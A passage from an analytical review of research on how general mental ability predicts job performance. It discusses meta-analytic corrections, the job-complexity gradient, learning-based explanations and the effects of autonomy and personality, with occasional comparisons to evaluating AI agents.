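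They also compare job performance with marksmanship. In a sample of 14,892 people, reasoning ability predicted accuracy in shooting a handgun at a stationary target, with a validity of .27. If the newest estimate is right, GMA predicts marksmanship better than it predicts job performance. This would be very strange if supervisors' ratings were a good measure of performance, but less strange if the ratings mostly reflect other things, such as how well the supervisor gets on with the employee.

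The hands-on figures are probably the better starting point for the comparison with AI agents, since agent benchmarks resemble work samples. The .22 alone is not enough to conclude that general capability hardly matters for agents. The military evidence mostly covers shorter and more standard tasks, so the .5 is an unreliable guide to long, complex projects.

### Is the complexity gradient an artefact?

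The corrections could have produced the gradient if they raised the figures for complex jobs more than those for simple ones. We can test this by applying the same two corrections, with a reliability of .60 and a *u* of .67, to the average GATB correlations at every level of complexity.

| | Complex | Medium | Simple | Complex minus simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter's studies, uncorrected | .30 | .27 | .20 | .10 |
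| Corrected for rating error | .39 | .35 | .26 | .13 |
| Corrected for range restriction as well | .53 | .49 | .37 | .16 |
| Later studies, uncorrected | .16 | .21 | .18 | −.02 |
| Corrected for rating error | .21 | .27 | .23 | −.02 |

In Hunter's studies, the uncorrected correlation is .10 higher for complex jobs than for simple ones. The corrections multiply all the correlations by roughly the same amount, which widens this gradient to .16. If Sackett is right, the gradient should be reduced along with the average, to about .13. There is no gradient in the later studies.

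This calculation treats all jobs alike, but both corrections might need to differ by job complexity. Supervisors seem to agree less when rating people in complex jobs. Conway and Huffcutt (1997) found an average reliability of .60 in simple jobs and .48 in complex ones. Zhou and colleagues (2022), as reported by Sackett and colleagues, found .61 for non-managerial jobs and .46 for managerial ones.

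If the observed correlation is .30 in both kinds of job, correcting it with Zhou's figures gives .38 for non-managers and .44 for managers, a gradient of .06 that was absent from the raw data. Whether that gradient is real depends on why the supervisors disagreed. If they were careless or lacked information, the correction is right. But managers do different things in front of different people, so two supervisors might disagree because each has seen a different part of the job. Treating all of that disagreement as error would exaggerate the validity of GMA for managers.

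Unequal reliability can't explain much of Hunter's gradient. Using a single reliability for every job gives validities of .53, .49 and .37, close to the .56, .50 and .39 that he and his colleague published. If anything, lower reliability in complex jobs would mean that his gradient was too shallow. Conway and Huffcutt's reliability figures are the most favourable assumption about ratings. With them, and no correction for range restriction, the gradient in Hunter's studies is steeper, with a validity of .43 in complex jobs and .26 in simple ones. In the later studies, the same assumption only makes validity equal in complex and simple jobs, at about .23.

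Range restriction is a bigger problem for the upper end of the gradient, because the difference Salgado and Moscoso found between medium and complex jobs depends almost entirely on correcting for it. If Sackett is right that most studies involve little restriction, much of that difference may not be real. The difference between simple jobs and the rest would remain, because it already appears in the raw correlations.

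Kulikowski's point about people sorting themselves into jobs applies more strongly to the gradient than to the average. If a random sample of adults were given jobs as structural engineers, GMA would presumably predict their performance very well, because many of them could never learn the work. Among people who have engineering degrees and apply for engineering jobs, it might predict no better than it does among applicants for clerical jobs. The gradient could then be real for the whole population but barely noticeable to any employer. Nobody can run the study with random adults, so the population figure has to come from a correction formula.

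Averages from recent studies can't settle the matter by themselves. The .22 in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* comes from 153 samples, totaling 40,740 people, in which the observed correlations averaged .16. After allowing for sampling error, the true validities differ between settings with a standard deviation of .11, which puts the middle 80% of settings between about .08 and .36. That spread is wide enough for GMA to matter more in complex jobs, but it could also come from many other things, such as differences in the tests studies use and in what they count as good performance.

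The corrections exaggerate the gradient in Hunter's studies but do not create it. The gradient's absence from the later GATB studies is the more serious reason for doubt, because the choice of correction formula cannot explain that absence.

### Why are the newer estimates lower?

Observed correlations have fallen as well as corrected ones, from .25 in Hunter's studies to .21 in the later GATB studies and .16 in this century. The choice of correction therefore can't fully explain the lower estimates. It also can't resolve the paradox that Cucina and Hayes see in validity falling while jobs become more complex.

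In an earlier version of the newest analysis, with 113 studies and a corrected validity of .23, Griebie and colleagues (2022) noted that manufacturing dominated the old data and that much more work now happens in teams. Supervisors in a factory could judge people by the quantity and quality of their output. Today they may also consider whether someone helps colleagues and works well with others, which depends less on GMA. Griebie and colleagues suggested that ratings could therefore become harder to predict from a cognitive test even as work became more complex.

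A shift to teamwork is a plausible explanation for the fall in correlations, but it doesn't fit the first part of the fall very well. Correlations had already dropped in the later GATB studies, which used much the same measures of performance as Hunter's. The shift could account for some of the drop since then.

If supervisors have broadened what they count as good performance, GMA should still predict technical skill as well as before, and its correlation with scores on recent hands-on tests should still be about .5. If those correlations have fallen too, something else is lowering them. The answer would be useful for the AI comparison because most agent benchmarks measure whether the agent completes the task, not how well it works with others.

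### What the sizes mean in practice

The difference between correlations of .22 and .51 is less dramatic for individuals than it sounds. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test has a Φ(*r* / √(1 − *r*²)) chance of also being above average in performance, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. That chance is about 59% if the correlation is .22 and 72% if it is .51.

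| Validity | Chance of above-average performance | Share of variance in performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| .22 | 59% | 5% |
| .31 | 63% | 10% |
| .50 | 72% | 25% |

An employer who relies on the test will often be wrong about individuals at any of these values. At a correlation of .22, about four in ten people who score one standard deviation above average will be below-average workers. But a company that hires thousands of people could still gain a lot from raising the chance that each hire is above average from 50% to 59%, especially as the tests are cheap.

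Revising the estimates also changed how GMA compares with other ways of choosing workers. These are the validities for some common methods in 1998 and in Sackett and colleagues' revision:

| Method | 1998 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 |
| Biographical questionnaires, scored by what predicts performance | .35 | .38 |
| Work sample tests | .54 | .33 |
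| GMA tests | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 |
| Years of experience in the job | .18 | .07 |

GMA drops from near the top to fifth place, behind four methods that are all specific to a job. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for the field's old advice to test people on samples of the work they will do instead of looking for signs of an underlying trait. GMA drops further, to twelfth, if we use the .23 from the earlier version of the newest analysis.

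The exact order of the predictors is somewhat uncertain. Structured interviews have an average validity of .42, but the middle 80% of settings range from .18 to .66, so a badly designed interview may well do worse than an ability test. Cucina and Hayes point out that job knowledge tests correlate about .50 with GMA, so an employer who replaces ability tests with knowledge tests is still partly selecting on ability. Work samples were slightly ahead of GMA even in 1998, but GMA now looks like one useful predictor among several.

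General mental ability (GMA) also seems to add less to other selection methods. Leaving it out of a combination of six methods cut the combination's validity from .66 to .46 under the old estimates, but only from .61 to .56 under the revised ones. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) similarly concluded that leaving out GMA tests generally has little or no effect on validity.

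If the same holds for AI agents, a company should learn more from trying a model on a sample of its own work than from the model's general capability score. This is also easier to do with agents than with people, since a company can give a model hundreds of trial tasks before relying on it.

General ability keeps its advantage when applicants have never done the job, because they can't take a knowledge test or a work sample in it. The 1998 review's claim that general ability was the best predictor applied specifically to hiring people without experience. Sackett and his co-authors still consider it the best available predictor for jobs with long and expensive training, although nobody has yet reworked the training estimates in light of their criticism. Cucina and Hayes doubt that reworking them would change much, because studies that used other corrections also found high validities for training,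 such as .55 across ten US Navy schools with 26,097 trainees.

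## Why would ability matter more in complex work?

Psychologists have a fairly good explanation of why people with higher GMA do better at work: they learn their jobs faster and more thoroughly. It is harder to explain why ability would matter more in complex jobs than in simple ones. Complex jobs may give workers more to learn, or they may require more thinking on the spot, whatever the worker already knows. Some researchers doubt that ability does matter more in complex jobs, because they think its importance depends more on what a job involves than on how complex it is.

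Frank Schmidt and John Hunter thought that people resisted the research on GMA partly because they couldn't see why its findings would be true. In a passage that Econlib (2013) reprints, they compare the findings to continental drift, which geologists found implausible because they couldn't think of anything that would move a continent.

### Learning the job

Hunter argued that ability improves performance mostly through job knowledge, meaning the facts, principles and procedures that a job requires. Brighter people acquire more of this knowledge, which helps them do the job better. Hunter tested this in *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance* (1983) by combining 14 studies of ability, knowledge and performance. *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents* (Ree, Carretta and Teachout, 1995) reports that the studies covered 3,264 people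 and that ability had its main effect on job knowledge. Knowledge then had a large effect on both work samples and supervisors' ratings.

Hunter found no direct effect of ability on the ratings. We would expect one if supervisors simply gave higher marks to people who seem clever, so the result is some evidence against the idea that this bias creates the link between GMA and ratings.

His method, path analysis, splits a correlation into the different routes by which one variable might affect another. Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reports that in civilian jobs ability correlates .80 with job knowledge, and job knowledge correlates .80 with performance. If ability affected performance only through knowledge, we could multiply the two figures, and ability would correlate .80 × .80 = .64 with performance. The model treats anything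 above .64 as a direct path from ability to performance. The size of that path is

*c* = (*r*ₐₚ − *r*ₐₖ*r*ₖₚ) / (1 − *r*ₐₖ²)

where *a* stands for ability, *k* for knowledge and *p* for performance. Suppose that ability correlated .75 with performance. The direct path would be .11 / .36 = .31, and the path from knowledge to performance would fall from .80 to .56. Knowledge would still carry .80 × .56 = .44 of the .75, or about three-fifths. The direct path covers whatever ability does for a worker that knowledge doesn't, such as working out what to do when nothing in the training applies.

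Both of Hunter's correlations are far higher than the .2 to .4 that seems right for GMA and supervisors' ratings. This is probably because work samples are easier to predict than ratings and he used the kind of corrections that Sackett and colleagues dispute. The model's general shape is more trustworthy than its exact coefficients.

Path analysis also can't show that causes run in the order the researcher has drawn. Hunter's model assumes that ability affects knowledge, that knowledge affects performance, and that nothing else raises all three. But people also learn by doing a job, so good performance could increase knowledge. Good schooling might improve both ability test scores and job knowledge. And if the knowledge test is written, people who are good at written tests will tend to do well on both it and the ability test, which makes the path from ability to knowledge look stronger than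 it is.

Ree and colleagues' study of pilots deals with the problem of order better than most because it had measures from successive stages of training. It used the records of 3,428 US Air Force officers who had taken verbal and quantitative tests before a 53-week flying course. During the course they sat 11 classroom tests and made six check flights, graded by examiners who had not flown with them in daily training. Ability affected the officers' flying only through their job knowledge. Prior knowledge of aviation made almost no difference to how much they learned later, though it helped on the early flights.

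This is good evidence that ability helps people learn, but weaker evidence that it has no other effect. All the officers had little flying experience, which Ree and colleagues suggest might explain why they found no direct effect. The study also left out trainees who didn't finish the course, typically about 22%. If some of them knew the procedures but couldn't apply them quickly enough in the air, the study would have left out the people for whom a direct effect was largest.

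Borman, White and colleagues (1991), in *Models of Supervisory Job Performance Ratings*, got a similar result with 4,362 US Army soldiers in nine jobs. They confirmed Hunter's model only in part, because a simpler one fitted their data. In Ree and colleagues' summary, ability affected the soldiers' knowledge, knowledge affected their proficiency at tasks, and proficiency affected the ratings their supervisors gave them. The model didn't need a direct path from ability to proficiency, which Borman and his co-authors attributed to the soldiers having similar amounts of experience.

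Hunter and Schmidt had expected the direct effects of ability on performance to be small in the armed forces, because military training is highly structured. A soldier who has learned the correct procedure for fixing a fault needs to reason about it less. The direct effects should be larger in work without set procedures.

### Does learning explain the complexity gradient?

Hunter's model can explain why ability matters more in complex jobs. Someone who feeds material into a machine can probably learn nearly everything the job requires in a few weeks. After that, a faster learner has little advantage, because there is little left to learn. An engineer always has more to learn, so faster learners continue to know more than slower ones.

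This explanation fits the clearest part of the gradient, the gap between simple jobs and the rest. It doesn't predict much of a rise from medium to high complexity, since a moderately complex job may already contain more than most people learn. That is consistent with the evidence for such a rise, which is weak.

The problem for this explanation is that GMA doesn't clearly predict training success better for complex jobs than for simple ones. This may be because a training course for a simple job lasts only a few weeks, so it still separates fast learners from slow ones. The slow learners would catch up afterwards in simple jobs but not in complex ones. Or the gradient may come mainly from the direct path. Researchers could test this by estimating both paths separately for simple and complex jobs. A study of one job, such as flying, can't do this, nor can a study of soldiers who all follow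 set procedures.

### Handling complex information

Gottfredson offers a broader explanation. She argues that GMA is essentially the ability to deal with complex information, so it gives people a larger advantage in more complex tasks. Learning a job is a complex task, so her account includes Hunter's, but it also predicts that ability will help workers who already know their jobs well.

Gottfredson doubted the view, held by many of her fellow sociologists, that intelligence helped people get good jobs but not do them well. She explains in *g Theory* that she couldn't test this with the correlation between ability and performance, because she wanted to know whether some work inherently requires harder thinking. She therefore studied jobs instead of workers. She collected information on the duties, requirements and working conditions of a large number of occupations, then ran a factor analysis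 on it. The same method produces g when it is applied to people and their test scores instead of occupations and their requirements.

Occupations differed mainly in their cognitive complexity. Narrower abilities, such as spatial or verbal ability, distinguished only between occupations at the same general level. The US Department of Labor's complexity ratings correlated highly with occupational prestige, which correlated highly with the average IQ of the people in each occupation.

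Gottfredson thinks this hierarchy developed through ordinary sorting. When brighter people move into an occupation, they take on its harder tasks, and the easier ones pass to other workers or other jobs. Over time, the demands of occupations and the average ability of their workers come to match. This is plausible, and it implies that a job's complexity depends partly on who does it.

Gottfredson's job analysis is good evidence that complex jobs require more ability, but it doesn't show that ability predicts performance better in those jobs. If a job requires a score of 120, ability predicts performance in it only if scores above 120 keep making a difference. Gottfredson believes they do, but the evidence for that has to come from studies of workers.

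### Is the complexity account circular?

If a complex job is one that needs a lot of reasoning, and GMA is the ability to reason, then complex jobs need more GMA by definition. Gottfredson's own definitions are open to this criticism. She quotes the psychologist John Carroll, who defined an ability by the levels of task difficulty at which people succeed, and she adds that tasks define abilities. If the difficulty of a task is just the amount of ability it takes, then the claim that difficult tasks take more ability is not an empirical finding.

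The criticism that the claim is true by definition doesn't apply to the gradient itself. Researchers coded complexity from job descriptions and calculated validity from workers' test scores and performance ratings. The two could have turned out to be unrelated, and in the later GATB studies they more or less were.

The explanation of the gradient is at greater risk of being circular. Saying that GMA predicts performance better in jobs that involve "synthesizing" because these jobs need more thinking explains little, since synthesizing is a kind of thinking. A better explanation would identify what makes a task complex without mentioning ability, such as the number of things a worker has to keep in mind at once. We can do this for some test questions, such as repeating digits backwards, which adds a step to repeating them forwards. For whole jobs, the codes in the *Dictionary of Occupational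 Titles* are the nearest equivalent, but they largely describe mental operations.

*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* argues that psychologists lacked a clear theory of what goes on in the mind during an IQ test, so they justified the tests by showing that scores correlate with other supposed signs of intelligence, including job performance. But if good job performance is our evidence that the tests measure intelligence, we need separate evidence before we can say that intelligence explains why the tests predict performance.

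### Does content matter as well as complexity?

Researchers can avoid the circularity by making the same task harder and checking whether ability then matters more. The psychologists Phillip Ackerman and Anna Cianciolo did this with 81 adults, according to EHS Today's *Testing for Specific Abilities Might be Better Predictor of Job Performance*. They tested the participants' spatial ability, numerical ability, memory and scanning, and combined the spatial and numerical scores into a measure of general ability. Then they trained everyone on a realistic air traffic control simulator.

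The researchers varied the task's complexity, for example by changing the number of arriving planes. They also varied its content, so that some versions relied more on spatial problem-solving and others on quick perception. Specific abilities predicted performance, but the task's complexity made no difference to how well ability predicted it.

This result counts against Gottfredson's view. The experiment also avoids the main problems with the job studies, because the same people did every version and no employer had selected them for it. But the sample was small. In a group of 81, a correlation of .40 has a 95% confidence interval of about .20 to .57. Comparing the same people across versions is more precise than this interval implies, but the experiment could still easily have missed a difference of .10, the uncorrected gap between simple and complex jobs in Hunter's data.

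The range of complexity was probably narrow too. Directing a few planes is still air traffic control, and extra planes may add work without requiring a different kind of thinking. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the difference between controlling planes and feeding a machine. It is better evidence against the idea that ability matters steadily more as fairly complex jobs become more complex. The results were preliminary, but this one is consistent with the other evidence, which only weakly supports a gradient between medium and complex jobs.

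Ackerman concludes that employers should test for the abilities that a job's content requires. For example, a test of numerical ability might predict success in both accounting and bookkeeping, although accounting is more complex. Most of the older research supports testing general ability, or g, instead. Ree, Earles and Teachout titled their 1994 paper *Predicting Job Performance: Not Much More Than g*. As measured by the US military's entrance tests, g was the best predictor of how well people did the technical core of their jobs, and narrower abilities added very little to the prediction.

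Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, argue that such studies were almost bound to get this result, because researchers had mostly tested the narrow abilities closest to GMA, such as verbal and quantitative ability. In one analysis of the military tests, all but two subtests had loadings above .79 on the general factor, meaning they correlated very highly with it. The military has since removed the other two.

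A little algebra shows why this matters. The extra share of variance that a narrow ability explains, once we already know someone's GMA, is

Δ*R*² = (*r*ₙₚ − *r*₉ₚ*r*ₙ₉)² / (1 − *r*ₙ₉²)

where *n* is the narrow ability, *g* is GMA (written as a subscript 9 in the formula) and *p* is performance. Suppose that GMA correlates .40 with performance and the narrow ability correlates .35 with it:

| Correlation between the narrow ability and GMA | Variance explained by GMA alone | Extra variance explained by the narrow ability |
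|---|---|---|
| .85 | 16% | 0.04% |
| .60 | 16% | 1.9% |
| .40 | 16% | 4.3% |

The narrow ability predicts performance equally well in every row. It looks useless in the top row only because the GMA score already contains the same information.

Nye and colleagues therefore did a meta-analysis that covered a wider set of narrow abilities. The abilities least related to GMA added substantially to the prediction of task performance, training success and helpful behaviour towards colleagues. There was already some evidence for this from earlier studies. In a 2020 study by Nye and other colleagues, a test that drew on visual processing, auditory processing and speed explained a further 8 to 10% of the variance in training performance beyond a separate measure of GMA. But the test also required physical coordination, so some of the gain may not have been cognitive.

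Nye and colleagues' criticism of the older studies seems persuasive, but it doesn't show that GMA is unimportant or that employers can easily match abilities to jobs. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a test whose content doesn't match the job often works nearly as well as one whose content does. Nye and colleagues cite research in which different combinations of the military subtests had very similar validities.

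*Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* tested matching more directly, using GATB data from 23,994 workers. Tilt is the difference between two of a person's scores, so someone with 115 for verbal aptitude and 100 for numerical has a verbal tilt of 15. If content matters, a verbal tilt should help in jobs that rely more on reading than on arithmetic. Across 18 such comparisons, the correlation between tilt and performance averaged .04. The highest was .12, and four were slightly below zero.

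Those correlations are far smaller than the average uncorrected correlation of .25 between GMA and performance in Hunter's GATB studies. The comparison somewhat understates how well tilt predicts performance, because the difference between two scores contains the measurement errors of both. But the larger correlations came mostly from tilts towards verbal or numerical ability and away from spatial ability or the perception of shapes. Verbal and numerical scores are good indicators of GMA, so some of the apparent benefit of matching may come from general ability.

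Gottfredson accepts that spatial ability helps predict performance in the visual arts and the hard sciences. She also accepts that g is not dominant in groups that vary little in it, such as graduate students. This could be important in complex work, where most workers have already passed through selective schools and jobs. There, g may determine who could do the job at all, while narrower abilities may explain relatively more of the differences among the people who hold it.

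### Do less able workers catch up?

If ability mainly helps people learn, its advantage might disappear once everyone has had time to learn. Psychologists call this the convergence hypothesis. We can test it by predicting performance from ability, experience and the product of the two:

performance = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × ability + *b*₂ × experience + *b*₃ × (ability × experience)

The coefficient *b*₃ measures how the effect of ability changes as people gain experience. It should be negative if less able workers catch up and positive if more able workers pull further ahead.

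David Hambrick, Alexander Burgoyne and Frederick Oswald ran this kind of test in *The validity of general cognitive ability predicting job-specific performance is stable* (2024). They used data on 10,088 people in 31 military occupations, with scores from the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which combines mathematical and verbal tests. The interaction between test scores and time in service was close to zero, meaning that people with higher scores did better by about the same amount at every level of experience.

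This is strong evidence against the idea that ability matters only for beginners. The sample is large, the jobs are varied, and the researchers had objective measures of performance in each job instead of supervisors' opinions. Experience also mattered in many of the jobs, especially in the Navy and the Air Force, but it seems to have helped people of different ability about equally.

The constant gap is a slight puzzle for Hunter's model, because the gap should grow if brighter people keep learning faster, and close if everyone eventually learns all there is to know. Brighter people might gain a lead early and then improve at the same rate as everyone else. Ability might also keep helping directly, and not only through knowledge, after people have learned the job.

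Many people leave the armed forces after a few years, so the study is weaker evidence on whether workers converge over a 20-year career. If the weakest performers leave first, the less able people who stay will be better at the job than less able people in general, which would make convergence look stronger than it is. Mashburn et al. (2024) suggest that the qualification test may be better described as a measure of verbal and numerical knowledge than of general ability. If so, the finding is that people who had learned more before they enlisted continued to do better afterwards, which is less surprising.

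*Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) added experience to Hunter's model, using four studies with 1,474 people, and found that experience works mainly by increasing job knowledge. So ability and experience are partly two ways of acquiring job knowledge. A less able worker can match a more able one, but only by spending longer in the job.

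### What the explanations require of a worker

On Hunter's account, a worker needs to learn from the job and retain what they learn, because ability helps mostly through accumulated knowledge. On Gottfredson's account, the worker needs to make sense of complicated information as it arrives, including information that no course or past experience has covered. If the content of the job matters as well, the worker also needs the abilities that the job uses, such as spatial ability for an air traffic controller.

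Suppose an accountant reasons extremely well and keeps her professional training, but forgets each evening what she learned that day. She could solve a textbook problem as well as ever, but she would not remember which clients pay late, why last year's figures had to change, or which of her own methods have failed. If Hunter is right, she would lose much of the benefit of her ability, and less able colleagues would eventually overtake her. On Gottfredson's account, she would keep her advantage on problems that are new to everyone. But complex projects usually continue from one day to the next, so she would still have to spend much of each day working out what she knew the day before.

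We can't estimate from the studies of workers how large her disadvantage would be, because almost everyone in them could remember what they had learned the day before.

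## Does working without supervision make ability more important?

Working without supervision may make ability more important, but there is too little human evidence to tell. There is much better evidence that autonomy makes personality more important. The lack of evidence on ability matters because the argument compares agentic tasks to work that is both complex and autonomous, while the classic meta-analyses of general mental ability coded jobs for complexity but not for autonomy.

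### Autonomy and complexity

A trainee surgeon who operates as a senior surgeon directs every step has a complex job with very little autonomy, while a taxi driver has a much simpler job and works all day without a supervisor. If ability predicts performance better among these trainees than among taxi drivers, greater autonomy can't be the reason.

Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, used ratings from the O\*NET database to measure several features of occupations, including two that are close to autonomy. One is freedom to make decisions. Judges, hairdressers and chief executives score high on it. The other is independence, which means guiding oneself with little or no supervision. Anthropologists and taxi drivers score high on this, and database administrators score low.

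Freedom and independence are nearly unrelated across occupations (a correlation of −.10). A chief executive, for example, can decide almost anything but depends on other people to get it done. Freedom also tends to go with more demanding work. Jobs with more freedom tend to involve more varied tasks (a correlation of .50) and require more creativity (.44), while jobs with more independence tend to involve less of both (−.43 for variety and −.36 for creativity).

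People with wide discretion usually have demanding jobs, unlike most people who simply work alone. A study that found that ability matters more in jobs with a lot of discretion would therefore need to rule out job complexity as the explanation.

### Autonomy and ability in the same study

Morgeson, Delaney-Klinger and Hemingway (2005), in *The Importance of Job Autonomy, Cognitive Ability, and Job-Related Skill*, measured autonomy and cognitive ability in a real workplace. They studied role breadth, or how broadly people define their own jobs. One maintenance technician might only repair the machines she is sent to, while another also orders parts, trains new staff and suggests changes to the schedule. People with more autonomy, cognitive ability or job-related skill tended to have broader roles. Together, the three factors explained 23% of the variance in role breadth, equivalent to a combined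 correlation of about .48.

This suggests one way ability could matter more without supervision. Workers with autonomy are free to take on more, and brighter workers may be more likely to use that freedom well. But the result shows only that autonomy and ability are each associated with broader roles, and the two associations could be independent.

Suppose that an extra standard deviation of GMA adds 5 points to a worker's performance score, and that autonomy adds 10 points to everyone's. Ability then matters no more in autonomous jobs than in supervised ones. It would matter more only if the 5 points became, say, 8 when people worked without supervision. This would be an interaction between ability and autonomy, like the one that Hambrick and colleagues looked for between ability and experience. Describing the work as "autonomous" adds to the argument only if this interaction exists.

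Interactions of this kind are hard to detect. If GMA correlated .20 with performance in closely supervised jobs and .30 in autonomous ones, a study would need about 1,400 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Typical studies of GMA and performance have fewer than a hundred workers. A meta-analysis could avoid this problem by coding old studies for autonomy as well as complexity, roughly as Judge and Zapata did for personality.

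### Situational strength

Psychologists have a theory of why autonomy should matter, but they developed it for personality. A situation is strong if rules, supervision or obvious incentives make clear what everyone should do, and weak if people have to decide for themselves. Personal differences should show more in weak situations. If two call-centre workers read from a script while a supervisor listens, a careful person and a careless one may sound much the same. If they each have a month to improve the company's complaints process unsupervised, the difference will probably be obvious.

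Researchers have used the term rather loosely. Judge and Zapata credit Meyer and colleagues (2010) with making it more precise by identifying four things that make a job a strong situation: clear responsibilities, responsibilities that are consistent with each other, limits on the worker's freedom to decide, and serious consequences for other people. Autonomy is mainly the absence of limits on the worker's freedom to decide. A surgeon may have plenty of discretion and still be in a strong situation, because an error can seriously harm the patient.

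In an early test, *Autonomy as a Moderator of the Relationships Between the Big Five*, Barrick and Mount (1993) studied managers and concluded that a job's degree of autonomy affects how well at least some of the Big Five traits predict performance. The Big Five are the broad traits that most personality researchers use: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience.

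Judge and Zapata tested the idea across many occupations. They collected 125 studies, each of employees in a single occupation, with between 11,369 and 19,607 people for each trait. They checked whether features of the occupation predicted how strongly each trait correlated with performance. The table gives the regression coefficients for three of those features. A positive coefficient means that the trait predicts performance better in jobs with more of the feature, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

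| Trait | Freedom and variety in how the work is done | Serious consequences and responsibilities | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .30\* | .02 | .23\* |
| Emotional stability | .29\* | .00 | .06 |
| Extraversion | .35\* | .02 | −.18 |
| Agreeableness | .42\* | −.32\* | .31\* |
| Openness | .20\* | −.23\* | .20\* |

All five traits predicted performance better where people had more freedom and variety in how they worked. These coefficients are not changes in validity (a trait's correlation with performance), so the .30 for conscientiousness doesn't mean that its validity rises by .30. Judge and Zapata's model predicts that the validity of extraversion rises from an average of .12 to .29 in the weakest situations, where people have the most freedom and variety. The validity of agreeableness rises from .11 to .31, and that of openness from .08 to .16. These are predictions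 for the extreme end of the scale, so few real jobs would show the full increase.

The evidence on the consequences of errors is much weaker, since only agreeableness and openness predicted performance less well in jobs where errors are serious. Freedom to choose how to work mattered for three traits, so it seems to be the most important part of situational strength, at least for predicting performance.

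Measuring autonomy this way has some problems. O\*NET gives one rating for a whole occupation, but two cashiers may have very different supervisors. It is also hard to judge from a job description how structured the work is. When Judge and Zapata asked 81 organisational researchers to rate a selection of jobs, the reliability of a single rater was only .30 for structure, compared with .76 for the consequences of error. Averaging over many raters solved most of this problem, but one person's rating of structure would be a very noisy measure.

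The "freedom and variety" measure also mixes autonomy with something closer to complexity, because one of its three parts is how many different skills a job uses. For extraversion and emotional stability, variety explained more than the combined measure did. For conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness, the most informative part was whether workers set their own tasks, priorities and goals. So the result for conscientiousness is better evidence about autonomy than the result for extraversion.

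*Moderators of the personality-performance relationship*, a survey of employees, found the opposite of what situational strength predicts. In jobs with little autonomy, emotionally stable people were more likely than others to go beyond their formal duties for their organisation, but in jobs with a lot of autonomy, people were likely to do this whatever their personality. This result concerns one trait and one kind of behaviour, so it shouldn't outweigh 125 studies, but it suggests that the theory doesn't always hold.

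### Does the theory apply to ability?

Working without supervision plausibly makes ability more important. A good procedure leaves a worker less to figure out, so ability should matter more when she has to work out the procedure herself. Similarly, Hunter and Schmidt expected structured training in the armed forces to reduce ability's direct effect on performance.

Rules can even out the effects of personality on how people work, but they don't do the same for ability. A strict supervisor can make a lazy worker act diligently for an afternoon, but can't make someone who doesn't understand statistics work like someone who does. If the work is hard enough, brighter people may do better by about the same amount however closely everyone is supervised.

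Autonomy could even make ability less important. Sackett and colleagues think GMA predicts maximum performance better than typical performance. People tend to try harder when somebody is watching, so removing supervision would move a job towards typical performance. If Sackett and colleagues are right, GMA might predict performance less well in unsupervised jobs.

Both effects could be real, in which case removing instructions would make ability more important and removing observation would make it less important. Autonomous jobs usually lack both instructions and observation, so we can't tell from theory which effect would be larger.

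### Conscientiousness in complex jobs

Job complexity and autonomy seem to have different effects on how strongly conscientiousness is linked to performance. In *A century of research on conscientiousness at work*, Wilmot and Ones (2019) reviewed 92 meta-analyses, compared this link across eight occupational groups, and found it was weaker in highly complex occupations. In the University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success*, Wilmot suggests that employers filling more complex jobs might also consider cognitive ability or openness.

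A 2021 paper by the same two researchers, *Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups*, combined 15 meta-analyses covering 539 studies and 89,639 workers. Personality predicted performance best in occupations of moderate complexity. Conscientiousness was again a weaker predictor in jobs with high cognitive demands, according to the University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs*.

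The sample of workers is very large, but it covers only nine occupational groups, such as clerical, sales and management. With nine groups, a correlation between complexity and validity would have to exceed .67 to be statistically significant. The groups are also broad, with "management" including both people who run a shop and people who run a bank.

This trend runs opposite to GMA's, but the main changes come at different levels of job complexity. GMA's validity rises most clearly between simple and medium-complexity jobs, with only weak evidence of a further rise. Conscientiousness seems to lose validity mainly in the most complex jobs. Even if GMA predicted performance equally well in medium-complexity and complex jobs, it would still become more important relative to conscientiousness as jobs became more complex, because conscientiousness would be less predictive.

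One possible explanation is that conscientiousness helps people make up for lower ability. *The Interaction Between Conscientiousness and General Mental Ability* reports support for this and concludes that high conscientiousness may be unimportant or even harmful for task performance among people with high GMA. Complex jobs employ more of those people, so conscientiousness would predict performance less well there. Another possibility is range restriction. People who have finished long professional training are probably already fairly conscientious, so people in these jobs would differ less in conscientiousness.

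The average validity of conscientiousness is also somewhat uncertain. *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance* (Kepes and McDaniel, 2015) estimates that it is overstated by around 30%, or a correlation of about .06, mainly because small effects are missing from the journals. A similar adjustment would lower the corrected average in Judge and Zapata's studies from .21 to about .15. This would not weaken the case that complexity matters unless the missing results came disproportionately from one kind of job.

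The findings on conscientiousness are a good reason not to treat "complex" and "autonomous" as interchangeable. Jobs with more discretion tend to be more demanding, yet conscientiousness predicts performance better in jobs with more discretion and worse in more complex ones. Researchers who measured only complexity and assumed that autonomy worked the same way would have got the direction of autonomy's effect wrong, and they could make the same mistake with GMA.

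### Helping colleagues and breaking rules

Employers who leave people unsupervised care about how those people behave as well as whether they can do the work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between General Mental Ability and Nontask Performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh, 2014) examines organisational citizenship, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind, and counterproductive behaviour, such as theft or deliberate rule-breaking.

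GMA and personality predicted helpful behaviour about equally well, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. Personality was far more important for counterproductive behaviour, which GMA barely predicted. The weak link with GMA was somewhat surprising, because people with higher GMA are less likely to behave deviantly in general, and some earlier studies had found the same at work.

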